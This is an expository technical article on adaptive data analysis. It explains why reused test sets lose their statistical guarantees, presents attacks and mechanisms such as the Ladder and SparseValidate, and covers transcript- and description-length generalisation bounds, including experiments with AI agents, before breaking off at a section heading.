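# Adaptive Data Analysis and Transcript-Based Generalisation Bounds as Evidence for the Safety of Learned Systems

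## Why a test set loses its guarantee when it is reused

Adaptive data analysis, a field on the border of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how far we can trust conclusions from a data set when the analyst chose later questions based on earlier answers from the same data. Empirical scientists have long worried about this. The field took its present form when Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, posed the general mathematical problem of how many such questions an analyst can answer correctly from a sample of a given size.

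The problem arises daily in machine learning. A developer trains a model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole discipline depends on. A *holdout* is any set of examples kept out of training and used to measure a model's error, whether practitioners call it a test set, a validation set or an evaluation set.

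The developer wants to know the model's *population risk*, which is its average loss over the whole distribution from which the holdout came. A loss is a penalty for one answer, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Nobody can observe the population risk directly, so the developer measures the average loss on the holdout. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*. The *analyst* is whoever chooses the next model to measure, who may be one researcher, a team, or an AI agent that runs its own machine-learning experiments, the case that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) considers. A choice is *adaptive* when the analyst bases it on earlier results from the same holdout.

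Adaptive choices are hard to avoid. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's training settings based on holdout scores as common practice. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) gives the example of a company that checks each improvement to a system against the same internal benchmark before deploying it.

### One model, measured once

Suppose the analyst settles on a single model before anyone has looked at the holdout. The holdout contains n examples, drawn independently from the population, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a generalisation gap larger than any chosen size ε:

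P(gap > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

Here exp(x) means the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, so the right-hand side shrinks very fast as n grows. For 95% confidence, set it equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples this is √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model errs on 8% of the holdout, the analyst may conclude that its population risk is between 6.6% and 9.4%. The 95% means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn holdouts would give an error rate for this model more than 1.4 points from its population risk.

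The formula does not include the model's size, architecture or training data, which makes the method very useful for systems that nobody can analyse from the inside. The bound is a little loose. For a model that is right half the time, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an ordinary bell-curve calculation would give a margin of 1.0 point. The bound's margin is 0.4 points wider so that it holds for every possible population.

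### A hundred models on a fixed list

An analyst usually has more than one candidate. Let there be 100, all written down before anyone touches the holdout. Each has its own small chance of a misleading score, and the *union bound* limits the total: the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The events need not be independent, so the models may be near copies of one another. For k models, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, combine the two rules into

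P(any gap > ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

To keep the total at 5%, each of the 100 models is allowed only 0.05%. The margin that holds for all 100 models at once is then √(ln(4,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.0204, or about 2.0 points. For a million models it would be only 3.0 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. These margins are valid only if the list of models was fixed before any were measured.

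### The hundredth model

Now suppose the first 99 models stay on the list, but the analyst builds the hundredth after reading their scores. The union bound still holds, because it applies to any events. Hoeffding's inequality still bounds each of the first 99 terms by 0.05%, but it gives no bound for the hundredth.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is fixed before the holdout is drawn at random. The hundredth model was chosen using the 99 earlier scores on the holdout, so it depends on the holdout. A different holdout would have led to different scores and perhaps to a different model. For any fixed model, some rare holdouts give it a misleadingly high score, and Hoeffding's inequality correctly puts their share below 0.05%. But these holdouts differ from model to model, and an analyst who has learned something about the actual holdout can pick a model for which it is one of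 them.

The crudest case is a lookup table that stores the right answer to each of the 10,000 holdout examples and guesses everywhere else. Its measured loss is zero, but its population risk may be very high. This does not contradict the inequality, because if the table had been written before the holdout was drawn, those 10,000 examples would almost never have been the ones drawn. Scores reveal far less about the holdout than its full contents do, but they reveal something, and Hardt notes that a model begins to depend on the holdout as soon as a team changes the model because of a score.

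The hundredth score may still be accurate even though the guarantee is lost, and reused benchmarks have mostly been more reliable than the worst case would suggest. But without further argument, the analyst cannot quote a margin for that score. The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every adaptive step, though the amount of data needed grows quickly. If the analyst splits the 10,000 examples into 100 groups of 100 and uses each group once, the margin for each model grows from 2 points to about 20.

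### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe a procedure that uses harmless-looking scores to produce a large generalisation gap. A slightly stronger variant is easier to calculate. In this variant, each example's label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the example looks like, so every model has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The holdout again has 10,000 examples. The *mechanism*, the procedure that decides what answer the analyst gets back from the holdout, returns a single bit indicating whether each submission scored above one half.

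1. The analyst writes down 1,000 random labellings, each a rule that gives every example, inside the holdout or outside it, a coin-flip label.
2. The analyst submits all of them and receives 1,000 yes-or-no answers.
3. Wherever the answer was no, the analyst flips the labelling, turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0.
4. The final model takes a majority vote of the 1,000 resulting labellings, with a coin toss for ties.

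The score of one random labelling is an average of 10,000 fair coin flips, so it has a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 50%. Its average distance from 50% is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.4 points. Flipping the labellings that score below 50% moves them the same distance above it. After step 3 the labellings therefore average 50.4% on the holdout, a negligible gain over chance.

The final model takes a majority vote. Each of the 1,000 voters has a 50.4% chance of labelling any given holdout example correctly, independently of the others, so on average 504 are right, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 500, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, so it is right with a probability of about 60%. The same holds for each of the 10,000 examples, so the final model scores about 60% on the holdout.

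The model scores 50% on fresh examples because the answers in step 2 carried information only about the holdout's labels. The generalisation gap is 10 points. If all 1,001 models had been fixed in advance, the union bound would have limited the gap to 2.3 points.

For k questions and n examples, with k well below n, the gap is roughly √(k/n)/π. In the previous example, if the first 99 models are random labellings and the hundredth is their majority vote, the vote scores about 53.2%, which is outside the 2.0-point margin that would have covered a hundred models chosen beforehand. With as many questions as examples, a majority vote of random labellings scores 79%.

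Blum and Hardt's published version drops the losing labellings instead of flipping them. About 500 labellings remain to vote, and the measured accuracy in the worked case would be near 57%. They prove that, with probability two thirds, the gap grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), and that rounding the scores does not prevent this unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places, which is fine enough for the attack to work on holdouts of up to ten billion examples. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them used for the public scores, the final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and close to chance on the other 8,000.

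The procedure requires neither bad intent nor much adaptivity. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that in attacks of this type only the final step depends on earlier answers, and that combining models by weighted vote resembles standard techniques. They also show that the attack is easiest with two possible labels, and that with m labels, reaching the same gap takes at least on the order of m times as many questions. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 classes and a holdout of 50,000 pictures, their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 questions. The same ratio of questions to examples yields 10 points on coin flips.

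The attack also works on language models, without any coin-flip labels. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) took pairs of existing models and built thousands of random routers, rules that send each prompt to one of the two models. They then combined the routers that had looked good into a final router by majority vote. They ran this 250 times on each of four benchmarks. When the analyst saw only new record scores, the final router beat every genuine model on the reused examples, but not on examples never consulted, in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure was 95.2% when the analyst also saw task-by-task results for any router that no earlier submission had beaten across the board. No final router came first on the unconsulted examples in any trial. These are deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how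 often the same weakness affects ordinary development.

### Questions other than accuracy

In a *statistical query*, the analyst chooses a function that assigns each possible example a number between 0 and 1, and asks for its average over the population to within a stated tolerance. A model's accuracy is one such average, as is the share of people over six feet tall. Many standard analyses can be carried out as a series of these queries.

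Dwork and colleagues compare the data needed when the mechanism returns the sample average. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of queries if they are fixed in advance, but in direct proportion to that number if they are adaptive. In the coin-flip case, keeping the measured accuracy of 1,000 prearranged labellings within 2 points of their true accuracy takes about 13,000 examples, and doing the same for their majority vote takes about 250,000.

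They also give an example without a classifier. An analyst has n records of d numerical attributes, all of them pure noise with a population average of zero. The analyst asks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then adds up the attributes, flipping the sign of those with negative averages, and scales the total to have a standard deviation of 1. This combined score averages zero in the population, but its expected average in the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n). For 1,000 attributes and 10,000 records, that is 0.25 standard deviations, the same shift as in the majority vote example.

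### Three sources of error

A misleadingly high score on a reused holdout can come from testing many times, from picking the best of several models, or from adaptive dependence. People often confuse these causes, and the 1,000 coin-flip labellings help to distinguish them.

Testing many times makes it more likely that at least one measurement is far from the true value. Any single labelling has less than a 1% chance of scoring more than 1.4 points away from 50%, but among 1,000 labellings at least one almost certainly will. This happens even if the analyst publishes every score.

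Picking the best score biases the reported result upward. Each score alone is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the 1,000 averages about 51.6% because choosing the maximum favours lucky scores. The union bound's margin of 2.3 points covers both this bias and the repeated testing, since the winner was one of the 1,000 candidates from the start.

Adaptive dependence produced the 60%. The majority vote was not on any list of tests fixed in advance, so an analyst who corrects for 1,001 tests still reports a margin of 2.3 points when the actual gap is 10. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, draws the same distinction between cherry-picking and adaptive analysis. Statisticians have good corrections for cherry-picking when the set of analyses is known beforehand. In adaptive analysis, the number of procedures that the analyst might have run on other data can grow exponentially.

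A closely related problem in empirical science is *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can cause the problem if its details would have been different with different data. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) gives the example of a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men, tests only the men and truthfully reports one comparison.

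## Counting the possible transcripts

An analyst who never sees the holdout can learn about it only from the answers to their queries. If the number of possible answer sequences is limited, so is the number of models the analyst could have reached. A union bound over those models then gives a valid margin again, even though the analyst chose adaptively.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the reuse of a holdout as an interaction between an analyst, who submits models, and a mechanism, which holds the data. The mechanism need not return the loss it measures, because it can protect the holdout by limiting the information in each response. The *transcript* is the full record of the mechanism's answers, in order. After three yes/no questions, it is one of eight strings, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no.

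### One model for each transcript

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved the theorem that derives a margin from the number of possible transcripts. They call the approach description length, because it takes log₂ N bits to identify one of N transcripts. The steps below expand their one-line proof for model evaluation, along the lines of the fuller proof in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

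1. Fix everything that does not depend on the holdout: the training data, the analyst's knowledge and habits, and any random seeds. If the analyst tosses coins, imagine all the tosses made in advance. What remains is a fixed rule that turns the answers so far into the next submission.
2. List every transcript that the mechanism could return, and call their number N.
3. For each transcript on the list, imagine running the analyst and feeding in exactly those answers, whatever the real measurements would have been. Each run ends in one particular model, so the N transcripts lead to at most N models. Nothing in this step uses the holdout.
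4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of these models. For any one of them, the chance of a generalisation gap above ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).
5. Apply the union bound. The chance that any of the N models has a gap above ε is at most 2N·exp(−2ε²n). The real run produced one of the listed transcripts, so its final model is among them.

Setting the last expression equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

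gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The hundredth model still depends on the holdout, but only because the holdout determines which entry comes up on a list that is the same for every holdout. The proof uses only the number of entries, so nobody has to write out the list or predict what the analyst will do.

The theorem of Dwork and colleagues applies to confidence intervals, significance tests and the outputs of learning algorithms, as well as to generalisation gaps. Suppose that such a conclusion goes wrong with probability at most β when the analyst fixes the analysis in advance. If the analyst instead picks the analysis after seeing one of N possible transcripts, the conclusion goes wrong with probability at most N·β. This step holds however the data arose, and only Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples. The number of possible transcripts multiplies with each question, so three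 successive answers with 2, 5 and 10 possible values give 100 transcripts.

### The price of different answers

With a holdout of 10,000 examples, 100 questions and 95% confidence, the margin for the model the analyst finally picks depends on what the mechanism returns.

| What the analyst learns | Possible transcripts | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 models are fixed | 100 models, no transcript needed | 2.0 |
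| Yes or no, with at most five "yes" answers | about 79 million | 3.3 |
| Yes or no, without a limit | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | 6.0 |
| Accuracy to the nearest whole percent | 101¹⁰⁰, about 10²⁰⁰ | 15.3 |
| Exact accuracy | 10,001¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴⁰⁰ | 21.5 |
| Any 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴⁰⁰, about 10¹⁹²⁷ | 47 |

A margin of 47 points is useless, because a model that is right on 95% of the holdout might be right on only 48% of the population. For plain accuracy, though, 64 bits per score is too pessimistic. On 10,000 examples the accuracy can take only 10,001 values, however many digits the mechanism prints, so each score carries at most 13.3 bits. Blum and Hardt also observe that a score accurate to 1/n reveals only about log n bits. Counting 13.3 bits per score brings the margin down to 21.5 points, which is no better than splitting the holdout into 100 groups and using each once. If the mechanism gives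 only yes/no answers, the margin falls to 6.0 points.

These margins cover the final model. Covering all 100 submissions as well raises the margin only from 6.0 to 6.1 points. With yes/no answers there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, so the total number of possible models about doubles.

For each extra bit in the transcript, the developer needs about 870 more examples to keep the margin at 2 points, or about 3,500 more to keep it at 1 point.

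The boosting attack, in which random labellings vote on the holdout's labels, gives a check on how loose the bound is. With 1,000 yes/no answers, the bound allows a gap of about 19 points, and the attack reaches about 10. For large numbers of questions, the bound grows like 0.59·√(k/n) and the attack's gap like 0.32·√(k/n), so no proof could halve the bound when the analyst may receive any pattern of yes and no answers.

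The count can be much looser for other kinds of question, because it depends on how many answers were possible and not on how strongly each answer depends on the holdout. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* explains a theorem by Guy Blanc about questions answered from a small random part of the holdout. If the mechanism answers 100 yes/no questions, each from 10 examples drawn at random from the holdout's 10,000, the whole transcript carries less than one bit of information about the holdout on average, while the count allows for up to 100 bits. But each answer is much noisier, and the general form of Blanc's guarantee limits the expected error, which is weaker than a high-probability limit.

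### SparseValidate: paying mainly for the rare answer

A transcript with few "yes" answers can be described briefly by listing where they occurred. Dwork and colleagues used this fact to build a mechanism called SparseValidate. The analyst may ask any yes/no question about the holdout and receives the true answer. The mechanism stops after m questions or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first. If it stops early, the proof fills the rest of the transcript with "no", so every transcript has length m and at most B "yes" entries.

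The intended use is validation. The analyst works freely on the training data and asks whether each finding fails on the holdout. Each "yes" uses up some of the budget, so an analyst who seldom overfits uses little of it. The question can be elaborate, such as whether an algorithm that selects important variables picks a very different set on the holdout than on the training data. Guarantees based on differential privacy need answers that change little when one example changes. Counting transcripts has no such requirement, so the question can be as sensitive as the analyst likes.

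With B = 5 and 10,000 examples, the margin is 3.3 points after 100 questions, 4.1 after 1,000 and 5.8 after a million. The margin for a million questions with five "yes" answers is therefore slightly smaller than the margin for a hundred questions without a limit. The boosting attack gains little under this limit. About half of all random labellings score above one half, so the fifth "yes" arrives after about ten questions, and ten answers raise the attack's score by only about one point.

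A "yes" alone does not tell the analyst how large the discrepancy was. The mechanism can return a number with each "yes", but each number multiplies the count of possible transcripts by L, where L is how many values the number can take. Reporting accuracy to the nearest percent with each of five "yes" answers raises the margin from 3.3 to 4.7 points. Dwork and colleagues suggest that using a separate data set only for these estimates would often need less data.

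### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where the organiser publishes a ranking while teams are still submitting. It has one setting, a step size η, and works as follows.

1. Measure the loss of the submitted model on the holdout.
2. If this loss is lower than the current record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new record.
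3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

A team whose model does not set a new record learns only that it did not. Blum and Hardt accept this limited feedback because a hardness result shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can keep accurate estimates for many more than n² adaptively chosen models. A competition only needs the published record to be close to the population risk of the best model submitted so far. Blum and Hardt call the largest difference between the two at any time the *leaderboard error*.

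Tracking only the best score also limits the number of informative answers. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and each new record is lower than the last by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η records, however many submissions there are. Unlike SparseValidate, which has to limit "yes" answers, the Ladder therefore needs no separate limit.

The proof describes each transcript by listing the rounds with a new record and the value of each record. This takes at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits for k submissions, which limits the number of possible transcripts. A union bound over those transcripts then bounds the error. A smaller step η makes each record more precise but allows more records and therefore more transcripts. The best compromise is a step of roughly n^(−1/3), which is 4.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples. The leaderboard error is then at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound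 depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but it shrinks more slowly with the size of the holdout than the √(log k/n) bound for models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can beat the √(log k/n) rate.

The Ladder does not give a strong guarantee for small numbers of submissions. With a step of 5 points, its transcript is a non-increasing list of published values, each with 21 possibilities. For 100 submissions there are about 3 × 10²² such lists. The margin for all 100 submissions is 5.3 points, and the step can add another 5, so the published record may be off by about 10 points, compared with 6.0 for free yes/no answers. The Ladder does better than free yes/no answers when there are many submissions. For a million submissions, the same calculation gives about 16 points, whereas a million free yes/no answers leave no guarantee.

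In practice an organiser would not want steps of 5 points, so Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step size to set. It publishes a new record when the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two models' losses. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, because the usual theory for it assumes that models do not depend on the holdout. They ran it against the boosting attack with 4,000 labels, and the published score stayed within the deviation that random guesses produce by chance. For random labellings, the required improvement is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single score, so 1,000 random labellings typically set only two or three records. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

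### An attack on the Ladder, and a limit

The boosting attack fails against the Ladder because the analyst soon stops receiving answers. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a way to keep receiving them when the analyst already knows the right labels for an easy part of the data. The analyst submits a random labelling of the hard part together with deliberately wrong labels on much of the easy part, then resubmits it with a few more of the easy labels corrected each time, until the score becomes a record and the Ladder publishes it. Subtracting the known contribution of the easy part gives the score of the random labelling. The analyst repeats this with fresh labellings, starting each time from the new record, and at the end takes a majority vote.

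Every published score uses up part of the range between the worst and best loss, so the analyst can learn roughly 1/η scores in this way. A vote over that many labellings produces a gap of order √(1/(ηn)). With a step η of n^(−1/3), this gap is of the same order as the Ladder's guaranteed error, n^(−1/3). Hardt uses this to prove that no leaderboard that publishes something close to the measured loss whenever it updates can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). He gets past this limit, to an error of order n^(−0.4), by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores.

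The Ladder also depends on there being a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi consider benchmarks with several criteria that users may weight differently. Suppose three models are submitted in order, with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second is the best so far if the criteria count equally, and the third is the best on the second criterion alone. Each new model therefore sets a record under some weighting, and the mechanism has to release something each time. If users may compare models only on one criterion at a time, the possible number of records grows in proportion to the number of criteria. If they may use any weighting, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A number of criteria proportional to log k is then enough to raise the required holdout size to order √k, the same as for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions. This remains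 true when the mechanism names only the winning model and gives no score.

### What belongs in the transcript

The proof assumes that the holdout can influence the analyst only through the answers being counted. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state this assumption as two conditions in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a study of AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the result on the same benchmark. The holdout must be independent of everything that shapes the search at the start, and afterwards it may affect the search only through the mechanism's decisions. The transcript must therefore include anything that could have come out differently with another holdout and that the analyst could act on, even if nobody meant it as an answer.

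Transcripts of rounded scores are easy to count because the mechanism returns one of a known number of values for each score. Rounding to whole percentages helps, but the bound is still 15.3 points for a hundred scores. Sun and colleagues leave rounded scores to future work because their rule counts only decisions to accept or reject.

A crash message counts as an extra possible answer only if it depends on the holdout. If the evaluation program fails because the submitted file has the wrong format, it would have failed on any holdout, so the message gives no information about this one. But if the program fails on a particular example, such as a picture with an unusual shape, then "crashed" is a third possible answer. A hundred answers of yes, no or crashed give a margin of 7.5 points instead of 6.0. The margin grows much more if the message can quote the example. A single message of 100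 arbitrary bytes has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values and alone raises the margin for 100 yes/no answers to about 18 points. The mechanism can avoid this by returning "no" for every failure and keeping the error log where the analyst cannot read it.

Response time works the same way. A larger model takes longer on any holdout, so that delay doesn't add to the number of possible transcripts. But some evaluation programs stop as soon as the result is certain, so their running time depends on the holdout's examples. An analyst who can measure a delay of up to ten seconds to the nearest millisecond sees one of 10,000 values with each answer. Together with a hundred yes/no answers, this gives a margin of 22 points, about the same as for exact scores. Releasing every answer after the same fixed delay removes the problem.

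A colleague's remark counts if it depends on the holdout. Suppose two colleagues have each received 100 yes/no answers from the same holdout, and one mentions that larger images seem to help. The remark depends on that colleague's transcript, so the proof has to treat the two as one analyst with 200 answers and a margin of 8.4 points. They can then talk as much as they like without widening the margin, because conversation about answers already counted adds no information about the holdout. But if one colleague has read the holdout's examples, the count must include every remark that colleague might have made, and nobody can give that number.

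The same problem arises in competitions when one person holds several accounts. A Ladder that tracks each account separately lets the person collect records from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts the holdout must be about M times as large to keep the same error.

The holdout can influence the analyst in ways other than through its answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* points out that a language model acting as analyst may have memorised parts of the holdout while training on text from the internet. The holdout then influences the analyst before the first question, so the proof fails at its first step. Fresh data collected after the model's training can fix this, but a smaller count of answers cannot.

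### Why the count must come first

Suppose a team announces a limit of 100 questions and five "yes" answers. After 60 questions and three "yes" answers, it stops because it likes its current model. It then calculates the margin for a limit of 60 questions and three "yes" answers, which is 2.7 points instead of the 3.3 points for the announced limits. This is invalid because with a different holdout the team would have stopped at a different point and announced other limits. The calculation covers only about 36,000 transcripts, far fewer than the models the team might have certified. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* warns that the union bound does not hold for budgets chosen after seeing the transcript. The team may still stop after 60 questions, but it has to report the 3.3-point margin.

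Relaxing a rule midway causes the opposite problem. If the team plans for five "yes" answers, reaches the fifth, sees good progress and allows itself five more, the extra answers are outside the list the guarantee is based on. If it had planned for up to ten from the start, the margin would have been 4.1 points, even if it stopped earlier. Reporting 4.1 afterwards is valid only if ten was really the most the team would ever have allowed, and a team that has extended its limit once may well do so again. The same holds for a new metric, a lower threshold or a different mechanism adopted because of earlier answers. A change made for reasons unrelated to the holdout, such as a cut in the computing budget, does no harm, because it belongs with the things fixed in the first step of the proof.

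A team can keep some flexibility by writing down in advance what would trigger a change and counting the transcripts under every version of the rule. It can also divide the permitted failure probability among all possible stopping points, giving later ones smaller shares so that the total never exceeds δ. Sun and colleagues do this for every round and every number of accepted changes, so an agent can keep searching without a final round set in advance, but it needs more evidence for each further change as the search goes on.

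## Short descriptions of the finished model

Counting transcripts helps only if someone limited the feedback during the search, and for most published models nobody did. Thousands of teams have read exact scores off the same public holdouts for years, so there are too many possible transcripts for the count to give a useful margin. But even a very long search ends in one model, and a competent engineer may be able to build that model from a few lines of text.

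A short description limits the generalisation gap by the same argument as a short transcript. A *decoder* is any procedure that turns a string of k bits into a model without consulting the holdout. A fixed decoder can produce at most 2ᵏ models, so the formula for N possible transcripts applies with N = 2ᵏ. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a model with a 100-bit description has a margin of 6.0 points, the same as a model found with 100 yes/no answers. The formula does not depend on how many models the analyst tried. If a team trains one design from 1,000 random seeds and publishes the best-scoring result, naming the seed adds 10 bits to the description, and the selection affects the margin only through those 10 bits.

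Transcript counting limits the information the search receives from the holdout, while description counting limits the length of the finished model's description. An analyst who has read every holdout example gets no guarantee from transcript counting, but can still get one from description counting if the final model has a short description. A short transcript always yields a short description, because the analyst's fixed way of responding to answers serves as a decoder that recovers the model from the transcript. A developer can enforce a limit on feedback in advance, but nobody can promise that the winning model will have a short description.

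The formula also gives a minimum description length for a model with a given gap. Outside the 5% of unlucky holdouts, a model whose score is 10 points too high on 10,000 examples needs a description of at least about 280 bits, whichever decoder the developer fixed beforehand. The majority vote from the boosting attack has a gap of that size, and its natural description takes 1,000 bits, each recording whether the analyst flipped one of the random labellings. A lookup table of the holdout's labels takes 10,000 bits.

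### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, applied this argument to well-known image classifiers. They counted only the information a referee would need to reproduce the result from the public training data. This description can leave out the parameters, because training from different random starting values gives different parameters but similar accuracy. Listing the parameters would take millions of bits, and the full training program would also be far too long because it relies on large software libraries.

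The length of a description depends on what the referee already knows. Arora and Zhang's referee knows everything that was known about mathematics, statistics and machine learning when the holdout was created, which for ImageNet was 2012, and nothing discovered since. The referee understands "momentum 0.9" because momentum is an old optimisation technique. But the description has to spell out batch normalisation, which researchers invented after 2012 and which may have become popular because it raised scores on the ImageNet holdout.

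Arora and Zhang count the bits in a description piece by piece. They turn the formula for batch normalisation into a graph of twelve nodes and twelve arrows, which takes about 100 bits. A mathematical operation from their list of 25 takes 5 bits, and a layer type from their list of ten takes 4. The whole chain of layers in the 152-layer ResNet-152 takes 86 bits. They count English either at 1 bit per character, about the rate at which the best language models compress Wikipedia, or at 10 bits per word, which assumes a vocabulary of 875 words. Simplified Technical English, the controlled language of aircraft maintenance manuals, has a dictionary of that size, and they argue that it should be enough because training a network is no harder than flying an airliner.

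They also improve the formula in two ways. They divide the permitted failure probability equally among 5,000 possible lengths, so nobody has to fix the length beforehand, which adds the equivalent of only 12 bits. They also use an inequality that accounts for the error rate, since the score of a model that is right 95% of the time varies less than that of one that is right half the time. For ResNet-152 this cuts the margin from about 8.5 points to 5.0.

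The table shows top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the right class is not among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Counting of English | Measured error | Length (bits) | Upper limit on population risk | Length if the referee knows AlexNet | Upper limit then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 bits per word | 4.49% | 1,032 | 9.49% | 556 | 7.89% |
| ResNet-152 | 1 bit per character | 4.49% | 729 | 8.49% | 426 | 7.39% |
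| DenseNet-264 | 10 bits per word | 5.29% | 980 | 10.35% | 454 | 8.47% |
| DenseNet-264 | 1 bit per character | 5.29% | 741 | 9.55% | 362 | 8.08% |

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the current wave of deep learning, and later networks inherited much of its training procedure. The referee can arguably know AlexNet, because its designers developed it on the 2010 data and the submission deadline for their paper fell before the 2012 contest began.

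These limits are loose, at roughly twice the measured error. But they hold no matter how many models people have tried on ImageNet, whereas counting exact scores would have stopped giving any limit long ago. Strictly, they apply to the model that the referee would train, not to the published parameters. They also rely on an imagined referee, since nobody limited to 2012 knowledge has trained the network from the 1,032 bits.

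### Choosing the language afterwards

Any model has a short description in a language chosen to suit it. If R stands for ResNet-152, the description is one letter long. The proof excludes this case because the decoder must not depend on the holdout, and only somebody who knew which model had won would give it a one-letter name. But Arora and Zhang chose their vocabulary nine years after the holdout appeared, knowing which designs had succeeded on it. They admitted only items that existed before the holdout was created, with one acknowledged exception, the optimiser AdaDelta, which its inventor published in December 2012 without testing it on ImageNet. They still decided which ten layer types, out of everything known in 2012, would get a 4-bit name.

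*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes the standard correction for this kind of hindsight, which is to add log₂ K bits to the description when picking one of K configurations after seeing the data. If Arora and Zhang had picked the most favourable of a million vocabularies, all written before the holdout existed, the correction would add 20 bits and raise the limit for ResNet-152 from 9.49% to 9.55%. But nobody knows how many vocabularies they were, in effect, choosing from.

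A cruder check is to assume a language not designed for the purpose. A word from an ordinary dictionary of 33,000 entries takes about 15 bits instead of 10. If the entire description grew by half, the limit would rise to 11.0%, and if it doubled, to 12.4%. In their blog post, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Arora and Zhang concede that others might quibble with the coding and arrive at a margin of 6 or 7 points instead of 5. The objection therefore probably raises the limit by a few points without making it useless. It does make the second decimal place meaningless, and it would be unwise to rank two models on a 50-bit difference in description length.

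### An agent in place of the referee

An AI agent can actually play the referee, because a fresh copy has no memory of an earlier run beyond what its prompt contains. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports an experiment that relies on this, with eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying images on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, generating images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. For each task, the researchers set aside a holdout for the agents to query and a reserve set that no agent saw. All the agents were copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic.

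1. An *explorer* edits a training script, trains a model, receives its exact holdout score and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds. Each new best score marks a checkpoint.
2. A *compressor* reads the explorer's logs and best script and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other agents check the draft for gaps and ambiguities.
3. A *reproducer* receives the prompt and the training data, without the holdout, the explorer's code or its logs. It builds the model and may not tune it.
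4. The researchers measure the reproducer's model on the holdout and compare it with the explorer's.

The reproducers matched the explorers at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the result was the same with 32 tokens as with 64. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The researchers studied one text-modelling strategy in more detail. It had about 30 non-default choices, and they tested it with five reproducers for each prompt length. Performance held up with prompts as short as 16 tokens but collapsed at 8, where the compressor had left out the batch size and two details of the architecture.

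"Matched" here means only that the explorer's score was at most 5% better in relative terms, so an explorer at 94% accuracy and a reproducer at 90% count as a match. Reproducers given an empty prompt on six of the tasks did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. They reached 91.1% on sentiment and 79.2% on income. In the next experiment, the best explorers with one-bit feedback reached 94.3% and 81.9% on those tasks, so an empty prompt would probably have matched them. The matches on those two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the prompt contained anything useful. The match on gene expression is stronger evidence, since an empty prompt gave 61.8% and the best explorer with one-bit feedback reached 74.9%.

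### One bit of feedback

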